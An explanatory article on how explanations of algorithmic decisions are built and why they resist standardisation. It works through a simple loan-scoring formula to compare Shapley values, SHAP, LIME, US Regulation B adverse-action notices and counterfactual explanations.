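# How explanations of algorithmic decisions are structured, and what limits their standardisation

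## What is an explanation of an algorithmic decision?

An explanation of an algorithmic decision tells a person why a computer program produced a particular output. The output may be a refused loan, a ranking of job applicants, a diagnosis, or a series of actions the program took by itself. Computer scientists have worked on such explanations since the 1970s. MYCIN, an early medical program for diagnosing bacterial infections, used handwritten if-then rules, so its users could call up the rules behind a diagnosis. Most later programs have no such rules. Developers fit them to past data, and the result may be a formula with a few terms or a neural network with millions of numbers that nobody wrote or can read through. The field that tries to make these programs understandable is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

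Researchers do not agree on what "explanation" means. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, collects definitions that differ even on the aim. Some authors want decisions put in non-technical terms so that people will trust them, while others want a system's inner workings laid open to its users. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, complain that writers on AI often leave the term undefined, and they illustrate the problem with a refused loan. A bank that tells an applicant "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" has given a reason for the refusal but, like a parent who says "because I said so", has explained very little.

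### A small case and its vocabulary

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with this formula:

Score = 300 + 50 × monthly income − 10 × debt + 5 × years at address

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. Income lies between 1 and 6, debt between 0 and 30, and years at the current address between 0 and 10, so scores range from 50 to 650. The lender approves anyone who scores 350 or more. Ana earns 2,000 euros a month, owes 12,000 and has lived at her address for one year. Her score is 300 + 100 − 120 + 5 = 285, so the lender refuses her.

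Income, debt and years at address are the *features*, or inputs. The formula is the *model*, its output is the *score*, and 350 is the *threshold* that turns the score into a yes or a no. An applicant who scores 349 gets the same refusal letter as one who scores 60, so explaining why Ana scored 285 is different from explaining why the lender refused her.

A *local* explanation concerns a single output, such as Ana's refusal, while a *global* explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as how the lender's formula treats debt across all applicants. Besold and Uckelman point out that before a decision, a company can normally explain only the general mechanism, and afterwards it can explain the particular case as well. They allow an exception for models so simple and fully specified that anyone can work out a result in advance, and Ana's lender uses such a model.

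Agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, typically with a language model choosing each step. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that for agents, the thing to explain is a *trajectory*, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), rather than a single prediction. At each step t, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives an observation o. People ask why the agent picked one tool over another, why it dropped a strategy, or why it never recovered from an early error. A ranking of input features is poorly suited to these questions because the answer may lie in a search result from ten steps earlier.

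Any explanation has *content*, a *format* and a *recipient*. The content is the information it gives, such as the fact that debt lowered Ana's score. The format is the way that information is presented, which could be a sentence, a table of numbers, a rule or a "what if" statement. The recipient may be Ana, a loan officer, an auditor, a court, or the developer who maintains the formula.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) writes an explanation as z = E(ŷ, x). Here x is a list of features, ŷ = f(x) is the prediction a model f makes from them, and E is a procedure that returns one member of a set Z of possible explanations. Choosing a format means choosing Z, which could be all lists of three numbers, for example, or all if-then rules. E does not take the recipient as an input. The recipient is a decision-maker who receives z afterwards and who may know things the model does not, like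 a clinician who can look at the patient.

Besold and Uckelman would consider the recipient much earlier. They ask why a certain car is red and offer five answers that can all be true, including that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that someone painted it red, and that the dealer had only red cars left. The wavelength explains the colour in a physics lesson, but not to a police officer who has been looking for a blue car. On their account, a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is close enough to the truth. They conclude that no single answer from a decision procedure is guaranteed to explain the decision to everyone. If they are right, a standard can specify what a lender sends without ensuring that Ana receives an explanation.

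### Faithful and plausible

Most of the technical dispute is about how close to the truth an explanation must be, a question Besold and Uckelman set aside. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the two terms that researchers now commonly use. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* to the degree that people find it convincing. Other authors use "fidelity" or "persuasiveness" for much the same things, and many do not say which of the two they are measuring.

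An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful to the program's computation. For example, a developer can train a second program on explanations that people wrote and have it produce a fluent paragraph for each decision of the first. The paragraphs will sound right, but they need not reflect how the first program reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone with power, such as a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

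A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on. A trial in which users do better with explanations therefore cannot establish that the explanations are faithful.

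A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who misinterprets it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes this as a gap between what explanations appear to convey and what they provide, and attributes it partly to methods whose output only an expert can interpret correctly.

### Reading a model or explaining it afterwards

One way to get faithfulness is to use a model that people can read. Ana's lender does this. Its formula is three multiplications and a sum, so anybody who has it can check the 285. The alternative is a *post-hoc* explanation, which someone produces afterwards for a model that stays as it is. Such a model is a *black box*. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses this term both for models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and for models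 that their owners keep secret. Ana's formula would be a black box to her if the lender declined to show it.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that post-hoc explanations of black-box models should not be used for high-stakes decisions. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. She says the imitation cannot be perfect, because then the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

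Her other argument is that an imitation can match a model's predictions closely and still give a false account of how the model works. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both features correlate with race in her data, a simple imitation could closely match the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". She thinks something like this happened when journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, and inferred from the fit that COMPAS depends on race. The black box may also be unnecessary. By her account, a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors.

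The argument about imperfect imitation applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about a single output, such as that changing one feature would have reversed it, can be exactly true of a model without reproducing the rest of its behaviour. This objection does not affect the race example, where the mistake is to infer a mechanism from matching outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be verified. For example, researchers long took attention scores, the numbers inside a language model that govern how much it draws on each word, as a readable record of the reasons for its output, but later tests cast doubt on that.

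There is no such doubt about Ana's formula. But if she were given the formula, she would still have to work out which part of it is relevant, and that depends on what she is asking.

### Why this rather than that?

In *Explanation in artificial intelligence*, Miller (2019) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, because he thought most XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions of what a good explanation is.

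Miller's first finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. For example, "because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for doing either.

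The foil also makes explaining easier. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. Someone explaining in full why it labelled one a spider would have to cite legs, eyes, wings and stinger, but to explain why the label was spider rather than beetle, they need only say that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. Lipton's rule is to cite a difference between the history of the fact and that of the foil, and to leave out what they share.

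Miller also finds that people expect an explanation to give a selection of causes, usually one or two, rather than a full list. He cites a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, which by one count contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. People say the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals. They do not mention the oxygen in the air, although the explosion also required it, because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are abnormal.

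The cause people pick also depends on their perspective. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into the car of a Mr Jones, and asked them to finish a sentence beginning "if only". Participants who read that Jones had taken an unusual route home tended to imagine a different route, and those who read that he had left early tended to imagine him leaving at his usual time. Participants asked to imagine themselves as the teenager's family more often changed something the teenager had done. A lender and a refused applicant might likewise truthfully pick different causes from the same formula.

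Two further findings are relevant to scoring. First, statistics alone rarely satisfy people who ask for an explanation. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam and is told that most students did. Second, explaining is social, in that the explainer fits the answer to what the listener already seems to know.

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller also cites, disagree in part. They hold that some questions simply ask how something came about, without contrasting it with an alternative. The experiments are also mostly about accidents, illnesses and human conduct. Miller applies their findings to software, arguing that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will expect the same kind of explanation from them. That is a reasonable guess, but at the time he knew of no XAI study that had used people's habits of explanation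 to choose among the causes of a model's output.

Selection also gives the explainer some discretion. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a *justification*, which argues that a decision was good and need not describe how anyone reached it. If the lender told Ana that people with large debts often default, it would be justifying its formula. He also notes that a designer who mainly wants users to trust a system may prefer a convincing explanation to one that is more likely to be true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical, saying that explainers have an incentive to persuade and that pursuing persuasion in AI explanations is an ethical issue. This stricter view seems right for someone in Ana's position, who cannot tell whether the lender chose a reason because it was persuasive.

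Every format in use involves contrast and selection. Factor weights, which assign each feature a share of the output, measure that share against a reference point, such as an average applicant. A list of principal reasons includes only the few factors that counted most against a person. A counterfactual explanation uses the other outcome as its foil and lists only the changes that would have led to it. A rule leaves out whatever made no difference. Even the diagnosis of an agent's failed run picks a few steps out of a long log. In each case, somebody has to decide what to compare with and how much to include. Ana's formula doesn't determine either choice, because it contains no average applicant and doesn't specify how many reasons a letter should give.

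Suppose she writes to the lender and asks why. She may want to know why it refused her rather than approved her. She may want to know what separates her from a colleague with a similar salary who got the loan, or what has changed since the same lender approved her last year. Or she may only be curious about how it decides. The lender has the formula, the threshold and her three numbers. What could it truthfully tell her?

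## How do factor weights and lists of principal reasons work?

The lender could tell Ana how much each of her three numbers contributed to her score of 285. The simplest way is to read the terms off the formula: 100 points for income, −120 for debt and 5 for years at address. The sum is right, but it is an odd explanation of a refusal because it makes her income look like a point in her favour. Her income of 2,000 euros is low for this lender, but the formula adds points for any income.

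The trouble lies in the comparison. Reading off the terms compares Ana with someone who has no income, no debt and no time at any address, and this lender has no such applicants. Its average applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, owes 5,000, has lived at the same address for five years and scores 425. Ana scores 140 points less. *Factor weights* divide those 140 points among the three features. With a formula like this one, the lender takes the difference between Ana and the average applicant on each feature and multiplies it by the number in the formula:

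Debt: −10 × (12 − 5) = −70

Income: 50 × (2 − 3) = −50

Years at address: 5 × (1 − 5) = −20

Adding the three weights to 425 gives 285. Debt now comes first, and income counts against her. Researchers call such a weight a *feature attribution* and the reference point, here the average applicant, a *baseline*.

### Shapley values

Dividing the difference is harder when the effect of one feature depends on the others. The lender's yes-or-no decision is an example. An otherwise average applicant with Ana's debt would score 355 and get the loan. With Ana's income as well, the applicant would score 305 and be refused. It isn't obvious how much of the refusal is due to debt and how much to income.

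The usual answer is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. When several players earn a payoff together, it gives each player the average of what they add across every order in which they could have joined. To apply this to a model, researchers treat the features as the players and the output as the payoff. They start with the reference applicant's values, swap in Ana's one at a time, and record how the output changes at each swap. They repeat this for every possible order and average the changes for each feature.

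Three features give six orders and eight combinations of values:

| Values taken from Ana | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | 425 | approved |
| income | 375 | approved |
| debt | 355 | approved |
| years | 405 | approved |
| income and years | 355 | approved |
| income and debt | 305 | refused |
| debt and years | 335 | refused |
| all three | 285 | refused |

In four of the six orders, swapping debt turns the approval into a refusal. In the other two, debt is swapped first and the second swap causes the refusal. That swap is income in one order and years in the other. Counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, the weights are −4/6 for debt, −1/6 for income and −1/6 for years. They add up to −1, the change from an approval to Ana's refusal.

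For the score, the order of the swaps makes no difference. Swapping in Ana's debt lowers it by 70 points whenever it happens, so −70, −50 and −20 are already the Shapley values. Income took more than twice as many points off Ana's score as years at address did, but the two contributed equally to the refusal. Both sets of weights are correct, because they explain different things, the score of 285 and the decision to refuse her.

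The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the weight of feature i, and M is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have Ana's values and the rest keep the reference values, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

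For the yes-or-no outcome, adding debt to the empty set contributes nothing, because the approval stays in place. Adding debt to {income} or to {years} loses the approval, and each of these sets has a share of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. Adding debt to {income, years}, which has a share of 2/6, also loses the approval. Debt's total contribution is therefore −1/6 − 1/6 − 2/6 = −4/6.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason to prefer this division. They consider methods that explain an output as a base value plus one weight per feature, and they want three properties. The base value and the weights should add up to the model's output for the case (*local accuracy*). A feature that is missing from the case should have a weight of zero (*missingness*). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other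 features are present, its weight should not fall (*consistency*). They prove, using older results from game theory, that only Shapley values have all three properties.

The proof holds only for a given way of representing a missing feature. In Ana's case, a missing feature takes the average applicant's value, but it could just as well take somebody else's. The theorem determines how to divide the 140 points once someone has chosen to compare Ana with the average applicant, but it doesn't determine that choice. Other theorems limit what any set of weights can reveal.

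### SHAP and LIME

Lundberg and Lee's version is called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It handles missing features by averaging the model's output over the whole population, given the features already known, whereas the table above fills them in with the values of one average person. The base value is the model's average prediction when no features are known. Each feature that becomes known shifts this average, until all are known and it equals the model's actual output.

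For a formula that only adds terms up, and features that are independent of each other, SHAP reduces to the multiplication at the start of this section: the number in the formula times the distance from the average. Lundberg and Lee call this case Linear SHAP. (They print the formula's constant as its base value. For Ana that would be 300, and 300 − 140 is 160, not 285. By their own general definition, the base value has to be the average score, 425.)

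If income and debt are not independent, the order in which they are considered can matter even for a plain sum, and SHAP has to average over orders again. Suppose that this lender's applicants owe, on average, 2,000 euros less for every 1,000 euros less that they earn. Learning that Ana earns 1,000 euros less than average then lowers her expected score by 50 points for the income but raises it by 20, because one would now expect her to owe only 3,000 euros. Learning that she actually owes 12,000 euros lowers it by 90 points. In this order, income contributes −30 points and debt −90, instead of −50 and −70.

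A feature that isn't in the formula can also get a weight. If the lender knows its applicants' ages, and older applicants earn more, then learning Ana's age changes her expected score even though the formula doesn't use age. Assuming that the features are independent avoids this. Lundberg and Lee treat the assumption as an optional simplification and note that several earlier methods rely on it. But under this assumption, the program may have to score combinations of features that rarely occur, such as the lowest income with the highest debt.

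Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. Three features have 8 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. One solution is to estimate the values by drawing a random feature order and a random applicant from the data, swapping in the feature values one by one, and recording how the model's output changes, then repeating the process until the averages settle.

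Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It runs the model on many combinations in which some features have the values of the case and the others are missing, and then fits a straight-line formula with one coefficient per feature. The combinations do not count equally. One that has k of M features present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

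where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With ten features, a combination with one feature present counts 0.1, and one with five present counts about 0.0014. The fit therefore depends most on combinations that are nearly empty or nearly complete, where it is easiest to see what a single feature does. With none or all of the features present, the weight is infinite, which forces the fitted formula to agree exactly with the base value and with the output for the case. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. If the program runs only a sample of the combinations, as it must when there are many features, it gets an approximation.

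Kernel SHAP is a modified form of LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME looks for a simple model that behaves like the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many variants of the case. For a text, it removes some of the words. For a photograph, it replaces some patches with the average of the pixels around them. It runs the original model on every variant, gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original case, and fits a simple model to the results. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

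L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L is the squared difference between g and the original model f across the variants, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty on g's complexity. If g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME gives weights of −70, −50 and −20 for Ana's score when it uses the eight combinations in the table as variants and applies no penalty. Because the score is a sum, these weights are the same however LIME measures closeness. No sum reproduces the yes-or-no outcome. If all eight variants count equally, the best fit is −0.75 for debt and −0.25 each for income and years. These weights add up to −1.25, although Ana's outcome changed by only −1, from approved (1) to refused (0).

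Lundberg and Lee make this criticism more generally. LIME sets its closeness weights and penalty by rule of thumb, so its explanations can lose local accuracy, consistency or both. The weights they propose avoid this problem, which is useful to someone who wants to divide an output fully among the factors. It matters less to someone who wants to know how the model behaves for people similar to Ana, which is the question LIME was made to answer. Two reputable methods can therefore give different weights for the same decision.

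### Neither causes nor advice

The −70 for debt means that Ana scores 70 points lower than she would with a debt of 5,000 euros. This describes how the formula works and doesn't show that debt makes people default, or that it will make Ana default. Years at address may be in the formula only because people who had stayed put repaid more often in the lender's past data. If so, staying at her address would raise Ana's score without making her more likely to repay.

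The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, publishes an official commentary on American rules for credit notices. Its *Comment for 1002.9* gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason for refusal that the lender has to disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness.

The weights are also a poor guide to what Ana should change. The feature with the largest weight may not be the easiest to change, and changing one feature often changes others. If Ana took a better-paid job in another city, she would gain points for income but lose them for years at address. The weights don't show the pass mark either. They measure her 140-point gap to the average applicant, but she needs only 65 more points to get a loan.

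### The notice under Regulation B

Lenders in the United States had to give written reasons for refusing credit long before SHAP existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notices that give these reasons are meant to make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

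Suppose Ana had applied to an American lender. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender would have 30 days from her completed application to tell her its decision. If it refused her, it would have to either send the specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. If it only told her of that right, she would have 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender would then have 30 days to answer.

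The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the *principal reasons* for the refusal. Merely citing its internal standards or policies is expressly insufficient, and so is merely saying that Ana failed to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 285 and needed 350" would therefore be insufficient, even though it accurately describes what the formula computed. The lender has to name the features that made the score low.

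The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Each reason must be a factor that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The letter therefore leaves out most of the information in a factor weight. Ana would learn that debt mattered, but not that it mattered more than three times as much as her address.

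The commentary also covers decisions that are not based on a score alone. If a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. Some lenders score an application first and then pass it to a person. The reasons then come from whichever stage the applicant failed, or from both if the score was borderline and the person refused the application.

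A lender also can't satisfy ECOA by passing on a credit bureau's explanation of its score. Many lenders buy scores from a bureau, and a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to tell applicants the key factors that lowered the score. Those factors explain the bureau's score, but ECOA entitles the applicant to know why this lender refused her.

Regulation B comes with sample notices that lenders may use or adapt. The first form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons, each with a tick box, and has a 24th box for "Other". On a strict reading, only "Length of residence" is right for Ana. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income" also look right, but her lender's formula doesn't include the amount she wants to borrow, and it scores debt and income separately.

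The CFPB warns in the same appendix that ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Ana's lender should likewise tick "Other" and write "amount of debt" and "monthly income". If it ticked the closest listed reason instead, Ana might sensibly respond by asking for a smaller loan, which would not change her score.

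### Regulation B in late 2026

The rules on notices were still in force in November 2026, but the CFPB had withdrawn its guidance on how they apply to complex models, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). Krieg DeVault's law firm summary, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, describes the circular as a reminder that lenders still have duties to applicants when they use complex algorithms, including machine learning, in any part of a credit decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists May 12, 2025 as the withdrawal date for both this circular and Circular 2023-03, which dealt with the proper use of the sample forms.

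The CFPB called its withdrawal of the guidance "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and withdrawing them did not change its text, so the practical effect on Ana is smaller than the headlines suggest. The CFPB's section on notices makes no exception for models that are hard to understand, and the warning about ticking the closest reason is part of the appendix. A lender that replaced Ana's formula with a neural network would still have to give her specific and accurate reasons. But the agency has withdrawn its explicit statement on this point, which removes some of the pressure on lenders to take it seriously.

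The CFPB rewrote other parts of Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on July 21. The agency removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and put new conditions on special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes concerns the statement of reasons. KPMG (2026) describes a second rule, on small-business lending data.

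Advocacy groups sued over the changes shortly before they took effect, but no court suspended them, according to The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a separate suit on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Rouzer wrote for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the two plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. On November 8, The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) described the amended regulation as in effect but uncertain to last.

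The notices are unchanged, but the end of the effects test may make them less useful against discrimination. An applicant might learn from her notice that length of residence counted against her, and suspect that this factor shuts out one ethnic group more than others. Regulation B no longer supports a claim on that ground unless the lender intended that effect. The courts are considering whether ECOA itself allows a claim without intent.

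### The same refusal with a different list of reasons

Ana's lender still has to decide which factors are her principal reasons. The CFPB describes two methods that comply. In both, the lender compares Ana's points on each factor with an average for that factor, and picks the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

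For a formula like the one used to score Ana, comparing her with all applicants gives exactly the weights from the start of this section. Her debt gets −120 points and the average applicant's gets −50, so she is 70 points below average on debt.

Now suppose that the applicants who just pass earn 4,000 euros a month on average, owe 17,000 and have lived at their address for four years. Their score is 300 + 200 − 170 + 20 = 350. They owe far more than the average applicant, and they get through because their incomes make up for it. Compared with them, Ana looks quite different:

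| | Ana | Average applicant | Weight | Applicant who just passes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 2 | 3 | −50 | 4 | −100 |
| Debt (thousands) | 12 | 5 | −70 | 17 | +50 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −20 | 4 | −15 |
| Score | 285 | 425 | −140 | 350 | −65 |

If the lender compares Ana with all applicants, her notice gives amount of debt as the main reason for her refusal, along with monthly income and length of residence. If it compares her only with applicants who narrowly passed, the notice lists just monthly income and length of residence, and she loses twice as many points for her income as in the first comparison.

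Both notices are arithmetically correct. The formula, the threshold and Ana's three numbers are the same in each, and both sets of weights lead to 285. Shapley's method can't be used to decide which notice is better, because it was applied correctly both times. The notices differ because one explains why Ana scored lower than applicants usually do, and the other explains why she scored lower than people who barely got a loan.

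The second question has some merit, because people who ask about a refusal usually have approval in mind as the alternative, and the −65 in the last column is exactly the number of points Ana lacks. But the +50 is easy to misread as meaning that her debt helped her. It is positive only because the people in the comparison owe even more. The formula takes off 10 points for every thousand euros she owes, and without any debt she would have scored 405 and got the loan.

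Ana can't tell which comparison her lender made. The sample letter for credit scoring in the CFPB's appendix introduces the reasons as those for which "you did not score well compared with other applicants", without specifying which applicants. One more sentence in the letter would fix this and cost the lender nothing. Without it, a lender that would rather not discuss debt can choose applicants who barely passed as the comparison group and still comply with the commentary. The lender would probably be safe in court too, because ECOA protects lenders who follow the CFPB's official rules and interpretations in good faith, according to the National Law Review. The article is about the effects test, but the provision as it describes it is not limited to that test.

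A lender that uses a neural network has even more latitude. Both of the CFPB's methods assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't true in a neural network. The lender can instead compute Shapley values, with either all applicants or those who just passed as the reference point. For a simple formula, these would match the results of the CFPB's methods exactly. But when neither method applies to a model, it is hard to say what results would be "substantially similar" to theirs.

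Ana should be careful about treating either notice as a list of things to change. Both include length of residence, but she would still have scored only 330 if she had lived at her address for ten years, the most the formula allows for. The second notice omits debt, although paying off 6,500 euros of it would have got her the loan.

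## How do counterfactuals, rules and examples work?

"If you had owed 6,500 euros less, you would have got the loan" is a *counterfactual explanation*. It describes a change to Ana's inputs that would have changed the outcome, and she can understand it without seeing the formula or knowing anything about the average applicant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that people should get such statements for automated decisions, including favourable ones. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and argued that none of this requires explaining how the program works internally.

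Ana is 65 points short, and there are many ways to make up the difference. An income of 3,300 euros would be enough, since 1.3 × 50 = 65. So would a debt of 5,500 euros, or an income of 3,000 together with a debt of 10,500. No length of residence would be enough. The lender has to decide which of these changes to tell her about.

### The nearest change

Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change. They search for an altered applicant x′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant x and gets the target output y′:

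min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

For Ana, f is the formula and y′ is 350. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from her real values. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts, and the program raises it in steps until the output is close enough to the target. Developers can do this with the tools they already use to train models, except that they adjust the data and hold the model's numbers fixed.

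The distance d needs a definition, because a thousand euros a month and a year at an address have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of its values from their median. If five applicants earn 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 thousand euros, the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 3, and the median distance is 1.

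Suppose the spread among this lender's applicants is 1 for income and 4 for debt. Raising Ana's income to 3,300 euros is a change of 1.3 / 1 = 1.3, and cutting her debt to 5,500 euros is a change of 6.5 / 4 = 1.625. The income change is smaller, so the lender would write to her about income. The search gets closer to 3,300 euros as λ increases. With λ = 0.001 it stops at an income of 3,100 euros and a score of 340, with 0.01 at 3,280 euros and 349, and with 0.1 at 3,298 euros and 349.9. A score of 349.9 is still a refusal, so the lender should round the income up before writing to her.

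Suppose another lender uses the same formula, but its applicants' incomes have a spread of only 0.5. The distances are then 2.6 for income and 1.625 for debt, so this lender would write to Ana about debt. The advice differs because the lender has different applicants, even though Ana's finances, the formula and the threshold are the same.

Because this distance adds up absolute changes, it also tends to produce advice about only one or two features. With plain squared differences, the nearest applicant who passes earns 3,238 euros, owes 11,752 and has lived at her address about six weeks longer than Ana. That counterfactual is correct, but it changes three features at once, which would make it unhelpful in a letter to her.

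Wachter and colleagues had worse problems with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1, although the data has only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. Using the scaled distance fixed this and left the grade averages unchanged. For both black students among the five they list, the nearest change was a higher exam score and being white. Neither student could make that change, but the result is good evidence that the network uses race.

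### Features and actions

A counterfactual explanation can be true of the model without being true of the world. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about what somebody believes. A person may trust you because you are a Capricorn, and would stop if you turned out to be a Leo, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. In the same way, it is true that the formula would have approved Ana with an income of 3,300 euros and everything else unchanged, but problems arise when she treats this as advice.

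Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that people can change features only through actions, and one action often changes several features. A man who needs a higher income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. If the lender also scores length of employment, taking a new job loses him points, while waiting for a raise gains him some.

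If Ana took the better-paid job in another city, her years at address would drop to zero and she would need 3,400 euros, not the 3,300 stated in her letter. If she stays where she is and gets a raise after a year, she needs only 3,200. A letter that mentions only income also gives her no warning that she would lose points by moving. Barocas and colleagues consider this a serious risk, since she may not even know that the lender scores her address.

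Their second objection is that a distance based on how a feature varies among applicants reveals little about how hard it is for a particular person to change that feature. In one lender's data, 5,000 dollars of yearly income might be equivalent to a year in the same job, and in a competitor's data the figure might be 10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more. Whether a change is worthwhile also depends on the rest of her life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance would be foolish to stay in the old one to improve a credit score.

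Lenders also retrain their models, so an applicant may do what the letter suggested and still be refused. Barocas and colleagues note that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model has changed. Some models also approve people with two to four years in their job but refuse people with five, so an applicant who overshoots the target is refused. Overshooting can't hurt Ana, because more income and less debt always raise her score, but it could if her lender switched to a neural network without that restriction.

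The last objection is about the power the lender has in choosing which counterfactual to send. The change that gets Ana a loan at 12% interest may be quite different from the one that gets her a loan at 6%. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most and explain how to qualify for that. Ana might not realise that a better rate was possible.

### Several routes, feasible routes and causes

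One response is to send the applicant several counterfactuals and let her choose, since she knows her own circumstances. Wachter and colleagues recommend this. Their search method can find different counterfactuals from different starting points, so running it repeatedly can produce a varied set. A lender could also offer an online simulator where people try out changes, as the American company Credit Karma has done for credit scores.

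This reply works well for Ana but has a cost for the lender. Suppose she learns that any of these would have got her exactly to the pass mark: an income of 3,300 euros, a debt of 5,500, or an income of 2,900 with five years at her address. If she also knows that the lender uses a weighted sum, she has three equations with three unknowns. Solving them gives

income − 0.2 × debt + 0.1 × years ≥ 1

which is the lender's complete rule for approving anybody. A neural network would take far more than three counterfactuals to copy, but Barocas and colleagues expect that firms worried about trade secrets or gaming won't let people explore very freely.

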